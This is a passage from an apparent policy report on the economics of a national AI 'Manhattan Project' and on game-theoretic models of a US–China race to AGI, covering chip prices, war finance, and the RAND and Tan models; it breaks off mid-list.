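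It would also have to divert the chips from their current uses. If each of the 27 million chips would otherwise rent for $2 an hour, using them all for 100 days would cost $130 billion in lost rent, slightly more than a peak year of the Manhattan Project at today's scale. Customers would lose their chatbots and coding tools, and the companies would be unable to run their experiments. Dean expects the leading company to devote about 35 percent of its compute to research experiments in 2027 and a smaller share to training runs, so a government that put all the chips into one training run might slow the research that improves the next model.

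### What the extra demand would do to prices

Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out price effects. If the project brought new money, prices would almost certainly rise. In an invented example, companies spend $300 billion a year on chips, which buys them 100 units. The project then spends another $100 billion, and the companies keep their budgets the same.

| Extra chips that factories make for each 1% rise in price | Change in price | Project gets | Companies get |
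|---|---|---|---|
| None | +33% | 25 | 75 |
| 0.5% | +21% | 28 | 83 |
| 1% | +15% | 29 | 87 |
| As many as buyers want | 0 | 33 | 100 |

In the top row, every chip the project gets would otherwise have gone to a company, and the extra $100 billion only makes chipmakers richer. The real market is probably closer to the top row than the bottom one until new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028. A 20 percent rise in chip prices would shrink the training run in Berg and Ho's main calculation from 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations to about 1.0 × 10²⁹.

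The effect on general inflation would be much smaller. Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026 that AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation. An extra $122 billion a year is about a sixth of what the five largest investors plan to spend, so it would add a little under 0.1 points if the effect scales with spending. The effect could be larger because suppliers are already busy.

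A project that pooled existing AI budgets instead of adding to them could push chip prices down. Nvidia can charge high prices partly because its customers bid against each other, and a single American buyer would have more bargaining power. But lower prices would give manufacturers less reason to build new factories, so the saving might not last.

### Will governments take over?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger project than Berg and Ho's. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading developers merge "voluntarily", Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the companies, and its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's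 with Boeing.

He argues that start-ups can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, that competing companies would cut corners on safety, and that no chief executive should command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. On whether Washington could act so quickly, he points out that it was slow to see the danger of Covid but then committed more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000.

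As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner was largely right about the scale of spending but wrong about who would pay. Companies have funded it without Congress, which weakens one reason for a national project. His security argument doesn't depend on who pays, and his deadline has not passed.

Dean makes a similar forecast for China. In AI 2027, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and pools it in a single national effort. With a world total equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, China would have the equivalent of 12 million, compared with 15 to 20 million for each of the two or three largest American developers. Pooling is more attractive to the country that is behind, since it can nearly match its rival's biggest company even with much less compute overall. But the United States could respond by pooling its own compute. It would then have several times as much as China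 again, and both countries would have disrupted their AI industries without changing who was ahead.

There is little sign of this in China yet. Even Horinger has only a small share of Huawei's chips, and Chinese AI companies still compete fiercely on price. China may also have far fewer than 12 million H100 equivalents to pool. Huawei's sales of its main AI chip were equivalent to only about 690,000 H100s by March 2026. Dean also assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly.

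Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, agrees that AI will be enormously powerful and essential to armies, but argues that this does not mean governments will take it over. Electricity is also essential to every tank and missile factory, yet governments mostly buy it from private companies. An air force can keep its bombers secret without owning the power stations, because it only has to protect the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control almost the whole process of making them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

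This disagreement depends on how much a finished model can do by itself. If an army has to combine a model with secret data and special equipment before it becomes dangerous, it can buy AI much as it buys electricity. That analogy fails if the model is dangerous as soon as someone copies the file, because a spy who steals it gets nearly everything at once. Even then, a government could require guards and background checks at private companies, which would cost much less than taking them over. Tabarrok's account fits events so far.

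Some proposals for government control of AI would exist even without a rival state. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for taking AI away from oligarchs and mentions the threat to jobs and freedom. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution has led to calls for this kind of political control. If Washington did nationalise the industry, competition with China would not account for the whole cost.

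### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a civilian national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, it aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It is therefore mainly a programme for applying AI to science rather than for building AGI first.

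The Genesis Mission is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The total is about 6 percent of what the Manhattan Project spent in one peak year, at today's scale, and around 1 percent of what the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Nvidia promised the most, at $1 billion, followed by AMD at $500 million and OpenAI at $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Much of the companies' contribution is AI tools and computing credits, which may cost them less than the stated value.

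By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Congress has been reluctant to pay for more. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft offered up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Meanwhile, a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December kept the department at its 2026 funding. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

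The rejected request shows how an AI programme can crowd out other research even when the government barely spends more. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives the figures.

| | 2026 budget ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | 0 | 1,200 | New |
| Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 | −13% |
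| of which basic energy research | 2,678 | 2,146 | −20% |
| of which biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | −54% |
| All offices under Gil | 8,263 | 8,378 | +1% |

The House bill gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion and the new office nothing. Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, but the request would have moved $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science.

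The military's AI Arsenal would be a bigger commitment, but its $46 billion depends on a bill that Congress had not passed. That sum would be more than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak, though spread over several years. The main thing a national project could now do is pool the companies' compute, and neither programme does this.

### Taking supplies without outbidding anyone

The Manhattan Project had a priority rating, AAA, that forced suppliers to serve it first, so it didn't have to outbid other buyers for everything it needed. Congress gave presidents a similar power in the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed for the Korean War. According to Berg and Ho, the government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic.

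Suppose a factory makes 50 large transformers a year and has sold them all in advance. The government then places a priority order for ten. The factory has to deliver those first at its ordinary price, so ten other customers wait. If each of them is building a 100-megawatt data centre that opens three months late as a result, each would lose $178 million under the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The government would pay none of the total loss of almost $1.8 billion. The same delay to a hospital might cause a smaller financial loss but more harm.

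The American government can use this power to order Nvidia to sell its chips to the project first, but it can't order a factory in Taiwan to make more of them or a South Korean company to supply more memory. Priority orders would therefore mostly redistribute chips that Americans were going to get anyway. They would help more with transformers, turbines and construction in the United States.

Requisition goes further, because the government takes property and pays compensation. Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act to take electricity from existing power plants. The original act allowed requisition, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, along with the act's controls on prices and wages. Seizing data centres or power stations on a large scale would probably need a new law.

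The risk of seizure lowers the expected value of a data centre, even if the government never takes it. If the owner of a $10 billion data centre sees a 10 percent chance that the government will take it and pay half its value, the expected loss is $500 million. By comparison, in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a data centre of this value loses $543 million by opening a year late. Companies might respond to the risk by building less or by building abroad. If a government talked about a national project in 2026, it could therefore have less compute available for one in 2028.

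Once the government controls the compute, officials have to ration it among users such as the military training run, hospitals and advertising companies. Markets allocate compute by price, so an advertising company can outbid a hospital. Officials can put the hospital first, but they have no easy way to find out which of 10,000 businesses would suffer most from losing access.

### Paying for a mobilisation

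A government that wants a much larger share of the economy's output has to make others use less. It can do this in several ways, which differ in when the cost appears.

| Tool | Effect during the mobilisation | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes | Households have less to spend | No debt to repay |
| War bonds | Households that buy them out of income spend less | The government repays them, and they can spend the money |
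| Price controls and rationing | Households can't spend all they earn | They spend their savings when the controls end |
| Capped interest rates | The government borrows cheaply | Inflation, if the central bank has created money to keep rates down |

War bonds free resources only if people cut their other spending to buy them. Someone who moves $1,000 from a savings account to a war bond still eats and drives as much as before. Capping interest rates doesn't free any resources. The central bank promises to buy government bonds at a fixed price, so the government can always borrow at the chosen rate, but the bank may have to create a lot of money to keep that promise.

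The United States used all of these in the Second World War, when military spending reached more than a third of GDP. The number of people paying income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, but taxes still covered less than half of the cost. The Federal Reserve held the rate on long-term government bonds at 2.5 percent. The government rationed petrol, meat and sugar, and car makers stopped making cars for civilians.

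In the Korean War the government relied much more on taxes. Military spending rose from about 5 to 14 percent of GDP. Congress raised income taxes and taxed excess profits, so the budget was in surplus in the first year. The Fed stopped capping interest rates in March 1951. The government froze prices, but it had less excess demand to hold back.

| Year | Rise in consumer prices, December to December | Main events |
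|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 9.9% | Rearmament with few controls |
| 1942 | 9.0% | General price controls begin |
| 1943 | 3.0% | Tighter controls |
| 1944 | 2.3% | |
| 1945 | 2.2% | The war ends |
| 1946 | 18.1% | Most controls end |
| 1947 | 8.8% | |
| 1950 | 5.9% | The Korean War begins and people stock up |
| 1951 | 6.0% | Higher taxes, a price freeze and an end to capped interest rates |
| 1952 | 0.8% | |
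| 1953 | 0.7% | Controls end |

Price controls in the 1940s mostly postponed inflation. Households came out of the war with large savings and few new cars or refrigerators, and they spent heavily when the controls ended. The official figures exaggerate the jump in 1946 because they missed some of the earlier increases, such as when shops sold thinner cloth at the old price or some buyers paid black-market prices.

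People who had lent to the government paid for part of the war through this inflation. Someone who put $1,000 into 2.5 percent bonds at the end of 1945 had about $1,051 two years later. Prices had risen by 28 percent, so that money bought 18 percent less than the original $1,000 would have bought in 1945.

Prices hardly rose when the Korean War price controls ended in 1953. Higher taxes and the Fed's freedom to raise interest rates are likely reasons. But part of the inflation of 1950 came from families who remembered wartime shortages and rushed to buy sugar and tyres, and that buying would have faded anyway. Two wars are too few to separate these causes.

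An AI project would be much smaller than World War II or the Korean War. Berg and Ho's version would cost 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP, while the Korean War raised military spending by about 9 percent of GDP. Even if Congress spent $3 trillion over three years, one possible reading of Aschenbrenner's "trillions," the cost would be about 3 percent of GDP a year. The government could cover that with taxes and ordinary borrowing, without rationing goods such as meat.

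Price controls on chips alone are easier to imagine, but they would work badly in a world market. If Washington capped the price of memory at $300 while European buyers paid $400, Korean manufacturers would sell to Europe. Capping interest rates would also conflict with the Fed's policy of raising them to bring inflation down, which it did twice in 2026. A cap would reduce the Treasury's borrowing costs, but much of that saving could come at the expense of savers, whose money would lose value to inflation.

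### Austerity to make room for AI

In 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal raised the less drastic possibility that the government might impose austerity on the rest of the economy. Raising taxes or cutting other spending would free workers, power and savings for AI data centres.

A national AI project on this scale makes sense only if the economy is near full capacity. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, takes that view of the United States, writing that the resources now dedicated to AI "would not otherwise sit idle". If so, AI can grow faster only if something else grows more slowly. High mortgage rates are already slowing housebuilding somewhat, though voters did not choose this.

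Austerity mostly frees resources that an AI project can't use. Suppose the government cuts household spending by $320 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, and a tenth of what people give up is electricity, building work or electronics that a data centre could use. That frees $32 billion for AI. The other $288 billion is spending on things such as restaurant meals, holidays and clothes, and a waiter can't become an electrician in a month. Austerity in America also wouldn't make a memory factory in South Korea open sooner.

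Austerity would help more with finance. A government that borrows less leaves more savings available to companies, and weaker demand would let the Fed cut interest rates. But lower rates would also make mortgages cheaper, so housebuilding would recover. Housebuilders would then compete with data centres for electricians, which would offset part of the benefit.

The amount of resources a tax frees also depends on who pays it. Taxing the shareholders who have gained most from the boom would free very little, though it might seem fairest. By McKay's estimate, they spend about 3 cents a year for each dollar their shares gain, so a one-off tax of $320 billion on those gains would reduce their spending by only about $10 billion a year. If the same tax fell on families who spend everything they earn, they would have to cut their spending by the full $320 billion. To free resources on a large scale,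 the government would therefore have to tax ordinary households, as it did in the 1940s, or cut services they use. Voters accepted this during a world war, but they would be much less likely to accept it for data centres that may put some of them out of work.

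## RAND's two-country game of speed and caution

States can race for AI by spending more or by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of the second choice, and in 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a simpler game about it. In RAND's game, whether restraint can last depends mainly on the size of the advantage from reaching AGI first rather than second. That advantage looks small for ordinary economic purposes but may be large for espionage, cyberattacks and war, which governments worry about most.

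### Skill against safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

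A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams chooses

safety = µ/(e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When µ is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so cutting corners gains little. Enmity and extra teams both lower safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

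| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

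### Two countries and two speeds

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the earlier model leaves out the reasons anyone invests in the race. In their own game, written at RAND, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risks. The countries choose at the same time, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

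The country that comes first gets payoff A, and the other gets payoff B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm from a catastrophe.

A country whose rival is cautious can compare accelerating with holding back:

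[(1 − x)A + xB − c] − [0.5A + 0.5B] = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so c cancels out:

[0.5A + 0.5B − c] − [xA + (1 − x)B − c] = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The second result is always positive, so a country does best to accelerate when its rival does. The first can be positive or negative, and its sign determines which game the countries are playing. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game, and neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other stays cautious.

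If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, then (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. In the table, the first country's payoff comes first.

| First country | Second country | c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | c = 3: coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 6.6, 3.4 | 4.6, 1.4 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 3.4, 6.6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

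At these odds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if the first-mover advantage, A − B, is more than five times the shared cost. Even if a cautious country had no chance against a fast one, the advantage would still have to be more than twice the cost, because accelerating can improve a country's chances by at most 50 percentage points.

The total value of AI doesn't affect the game. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but if both countries received an equal share of that, A and B would rise by the same amount.

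The game also leaves out the financial cost of racing. Suppose accelerating costs a country an extra k in chips, power and interest. Unlike c, k falls only on a country that accelerates. With c at 1, a k of 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A k of 2 is more than the 1.6 a country can gain, so the country would hold back even against a racing rival. In practice, companies pay for most of the building and expect to profit from it, so k may look small to a government.

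### Profits while the countries wait

AGI may take years to arrive, and countries can change their minds in the meantime, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round, which could be a year, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect that round's returns from AI and choose again. If it does, they get the payoffs above and the game ends.

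The yearly returns are the ordinary profits and economic growth that AI already brings. Each country gets C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F.

In the simplest version, each country picks a speed and keeps it. On average it collects returns for p/(1 − p) years, and both can stay cautious if

(C − F) × p/(1 − p) > (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

When c is 1, the right side is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect nine years of returns, so a cautious country must earn about 0.07 a year more than it would by accelerating alone. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, the difference must be 0.6 a year.

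A country would probably not gain more from caution than from accelerating alone. The faster country's companies would probably have the best models and sell more of them. The profits from those sales would then make restraint harder.

The result is more hopeful if countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Restraint lasts if

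c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, and the right side is what it gains in the one year before its rival responds. If c is 1, the yearly chance of AGI is 10 percent and returns are the same at every speed, a country that starts a race loses 1 and gains 0.16. Restraint can therefore last, even though the same payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once.

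Returns probably vary with speed. When both countries accelerate, they bid against each other for memory chips and other scarce supplies, so some of their extra spending only raises prices. This makes D lower than C and strengthens the case for restraint. The extra profit from accelerating alone, F, may be brief, since newer models soon take most of a leading model's revenue.

But companies collect most of these profits, and a company may want to move fast even if its government prefers caution. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control the speed of development, but neither the US nor the Chinese government fully controls it.

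Restraint also depends on nobody knowing when AGI will arrive. If both countries knew that AGI would come in 2030, each would accelerate that year, because it would be too late for the other to retaliate. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in 2029, and the same logic applies to every earlier year. More accurate forecasts of AGI could therefore make cooperation harder.

### Why verification matters

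A country can punish a rival only if it notices that the rival has accelerated. The formula can be extended to a country that cheats in secret for several years, assuming the same payoffs, c at 1 and equal yearly returns.

| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Years of secret acceleration needed for cheating to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 1 |

Slow inspections may be good enough while AGI is far off, but they have to become much faster as it gets closer.

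Verification also matters in the coordination game, where suspicion alone can start a race. With c at 3, a country should hold back only if it sees at least a 53 percent chance (1.6 divided by 3) that its rival is holding back too. If officials in both countries put the chance at 40 percent, both will race even though both would rather not.

A country's choice between speed and caution in RAND's game is especially hard to observe. A country can accelerate by moving researchers and chips from safety work to building more powerful models, and the data centre looks the same from outside. Even the number of chips can be uncertain, as at Huawei's Horinger site. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI.

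*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets, so a state may prefer to pay for an arms race. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because they think its benefits would be large enough for states to accept some risk to their secrets.

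Another danger, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, is that an inspection showing a rival to be only weeks behind could lead both countries to cut safety further. Ideally, inspectors would confirm how carefully a country is working without revealing how close it is to AGI, but it may be impossible to learn one without the other.

Verification without a penalty is also not enough to stop racing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) proposes international agreements that leave a country worse off if it breaks the rules than if it follows them. With c at 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating alone, so a penalty above 0.6 would deter it if inspectors always caught it. If they caught it half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 1.2.

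One possible penalty is losing customers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) want democracies to admit foreign AI services to their markets only if others can check that the providers meet safety standards. Providers could use cryptographic records to prove which version of a model they had run. The threat of losing market access would put more pressure on a country that exports a lot of AI than on one that builds it mainly for its army.

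### How much is it worth to be first?

The argument for a large A − B is mainly military. If AGI can do most mental work, a country could run millions of copies to improve its economy and weapons much faster than its rival. In the strongest version of this argument, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* takes this view, and President Trump put it more simply in 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

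A lead of a few months could grow to years' worth of progress if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as used to take five years.

Jason Furman, the Harvard economist, doubts that being first will matter much in most of the economy. He told Sweet that AI companies may be building faster and faster cars when most drivers never need to go above 100 miles an hour. China and the United States will also learn from and copy each other's discoveries. But Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work".

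Diane Coyle's essay for the Bennett School compares AI to electricity, a technology with so many uses that one country's gain need not be another's loss. Electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains because factories and households first had to find good uses for it. If AI follows the same pattern, the country that uses it best may gain more than the one that invents it, and B could be higher than A. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a second-mover advantage would change their game.

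Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the military argument, which Furman's point about cars and Coyle's about electricity do not. They accept that a country with very advanced AI could overwhelm one with today's AI, but argue that this doesn't mean it could overwhelm a country only one step behind. It might need to be 15 steps ahead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories take time to build.

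A long lead would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that fell behind could therefore steal its rival's model, train its own model on the outputs of its rival's, or sabotage the rival's data centres.

They also argue that a sudden acceleration in AI research would make humans more likely to lose control of the technology, in which case no country would have the advantage. In RAND's game, c would then rise along with A − B. If both doubled, the stakes would be higher, but the countries would have the same reasons to race or hold back.

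Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not in any country's interest, but their illustrative numbers support this conclusion less strongly than they suggest.

| | Usual view of the race | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a country no longer gains by racing against a cautious rival, since it gets 3 either way. But if there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice, because against a racing rival it yields 1 instead of 0. For that to change, the payoff for racing alone has to fall below the payoff for holding back together. According to the RAND paper, cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research, which could be enough. Only the order of these numbers matters, according to the paper, and the order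 depends on judgements that nobody can yet test.

So far, being ahead seems to bring only a small advantage in ordinary markets. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and customers switch models quickly. This is weaker evidence about war, because a 12-week lead in finding flaws in a rival's computer networks could be very valuable to an army, even though a market share that lasts 12 weeks is worth little to an investor.

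Rivalry can also make being first more valuable. Catalini and colleagues measure a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rivalry coefficient, ψ (psi), times its rival's capability. If ψ is 0, the country cares only about its own AI. If ψ is 1, a rival's gain lowers the country's security as much as an equal gain of its own would raise it.

Applying ψ to A and B in RAND's game multiplies the first-mover advantage by 1 + ψ. When ψ is 1, the advantage in the example rises from 1.6 to 3.2. This exceeds the shared cost of 3, so the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes because each country minds more if the other has better technology, even though neither country's technology has improved.

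Catalini and colleagues conclude that such rivals will cut safety to the lowest workable level, largely because their formula includes capability but not the harm from a disaster. A government that also feared a disaster would have a reason to stop cutting safety sooner.

The two countries may also disagree about A − B, which RAND's game doesn't allow. Let c be 3, and suppose American officials think the advantage is 20 while Chinese officials think it is 8. The United States expects to gain 1 by accelerating if China holds back and 4 if China races, so it accelerates whatever China does. China would have held back if the United States had, but now it does better by accelerating too, so one government's belief in a huge advantage is enough to start a race.

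This may be close to the present situation. Rendall and colleagues find that belief in a race has taken hold in the United States, while China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that American racing could persuade China to join in. Rendall's two co-authors, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, made the same argument in 2025, so this is not independent support for it.

### Countries outside the leading two

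RAND's game includes only the United States and China, so it leaves out countries such as Britain, Vietnam and Brazil. A third country might get something like B whichever of the two comes first, and it would also suffer if a disaster spread beyond them. With B at 2 and c at 1, it gets 2 if both are cautious and 1 if either accelerates. It therefore never gains from a faster race, even when both leaders have an incentive to accelerate.

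Coyle argues that treating AI as an arms race harms these middle powers by making their policy look like a choice between two sides. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so a country's economic security depends more on its place in supply chains. Coyle wants governments to find their weak points, support open-source models and use public purchasing to help domestic suppliers. Vietnam, for example, combines a large national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships.

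*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, gives similar advice. Almost no country can control every part of the AI supply chain, so Späth thinks most should choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms, rather than waste money trying to build the world's best model.

Coyle and Späth disagree about how much choice these countries have. Coyle thinks most parts of the supply chain have alternatives if governments plan ahead. Späth sees near-monopolies in several parts, with no substitutes available soon. Späth is more convincing about the most advanced chips, and Coyle about models and applications, where many suppliers already compete.

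They also disagree about the leaders. Späth thinks the United States and China really are in a contest where being first decides the outcome. But he observes that open models usually catch up with the best ones within months, which is good for middle powers and makes it harder to see how either leader could stay ahead. He expects this to depend on whether companies can stop others from copying their models. If they can, A − B will grow for the two leaders and everyone else will have to pay more for good AI.

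### Who bears the cost of a disaster

In RAND's game, both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. This makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, for example if tension between the two leads to war, but less sense if it comes from the first AGI and the cautious country built it. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that the danger depends only on how cautious the winner is.

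The model also keeps the size of c fixed, though Abraham and colleagues note that two fast countries might be more dangerous than one. The table shows how much a country gains by accelerating under different assumptions, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3.

| When the countries lose c | Gain if the rival is cautious | Gain if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Either accelerates (c = 3) | −1.4 | +1.6 |
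| The winner accelerated (c = 3) | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| The winner accelerated (c = 6) | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Either accelerates (c = 1 for one, 3 for both) | +0.6 | −0.4 |

If only a fast winner can cause a disaster, a cautious country makes the world safer even when its rival is racing, because the cautious country might win. With c at 6, this makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. That can't happen in RAND's version, where a country can't reduce the danger once its rival has accelerated. But the same assumption can make caution harder. With c at 2, it turns RAND's coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates alone has a 30 percent chance of losing the race, which would avoid the disaster.

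The last row is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to accelerate only if the other doesn't. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic under their original assumptions, but it appears when two accelerating countries are much more dangerous than one. Each government then has a reason to convince the other that it will accelerate no matter what, for example by announcing a huge programme that would be embarrassing to cancel. If both governments do this, each gets its worst result.

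## Would a greater shared danger stop the race?

RAND's game suggests that governments would slow down if they saw a large enough shared danger. Two newer models give conflicting results. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a worse catastrophe does not slow a race already under way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a worse catastrophe could lead both countries to pause out of self-interest. The models differ mainly in whether a country makes a disaster less likely by waiting. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival is certain to deploy its own AI anyway. If there is even a modest chance that the rival will wait too, the size of the danger matters again.

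### Why the danger cancels out

In Tan's game, two states are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI and I is the cost of deploying it. The system is safe with probability π (pi), and if it isn't, each country loses D. When the winner takes everything, the two can expect:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

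The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves πV − I, so D cancels out. A state would rather lead than follow whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe.

The leader gains from deploying AGI on average only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When V lies between this threshold and the previous one, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more as the follower. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

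Suppose AGI costs $1 trillion to deploy, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and is worth $4 trillion to the state that deploys it first if it is safe. A catastrophe would cost each country $20 trillion. The state that deploys first can expect to lose $1.8 trillion and the other state $4 trillion, so each deploys if it thinks the other is about to.

| Catastrophe cost to each country, D ($ trillion) | A state deploys to avoid coming second if V exceeds | Deploying pays for the leader if V exceeds | Deploying pays for both countries together if V exceeds |
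|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

The suicide region is the gap between the second and third columns. Its width is (1 − π)D/π, which is a quarter of D in this example, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A larger D makes more deployments bad bets but doesn't prevent any of them. The values in the last column are higher still because they include the damage to both countries.

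In this model, the probability of a catastrophe matters a little, but its size does not. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 percent, the first threshold would double to $2.5 trillion, because the leader would be less likely to collect the prize. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not stop the race by itself. This is right if the disaster only convinces governments that a catastrophe would be large. The disaster might slow them somewhat if it also convinced them that their own systems were likely to fail.

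Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI is 80 percent safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first reduces the expected damage by a tenth of D, or $2 trillion, which is more than the cost of deployment. The state would therefore deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of AI executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. By the same arithmetic, a state that trusts its rival's safety work more than its own has a reason to wait.

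### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either races to superintelligence or pauses. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
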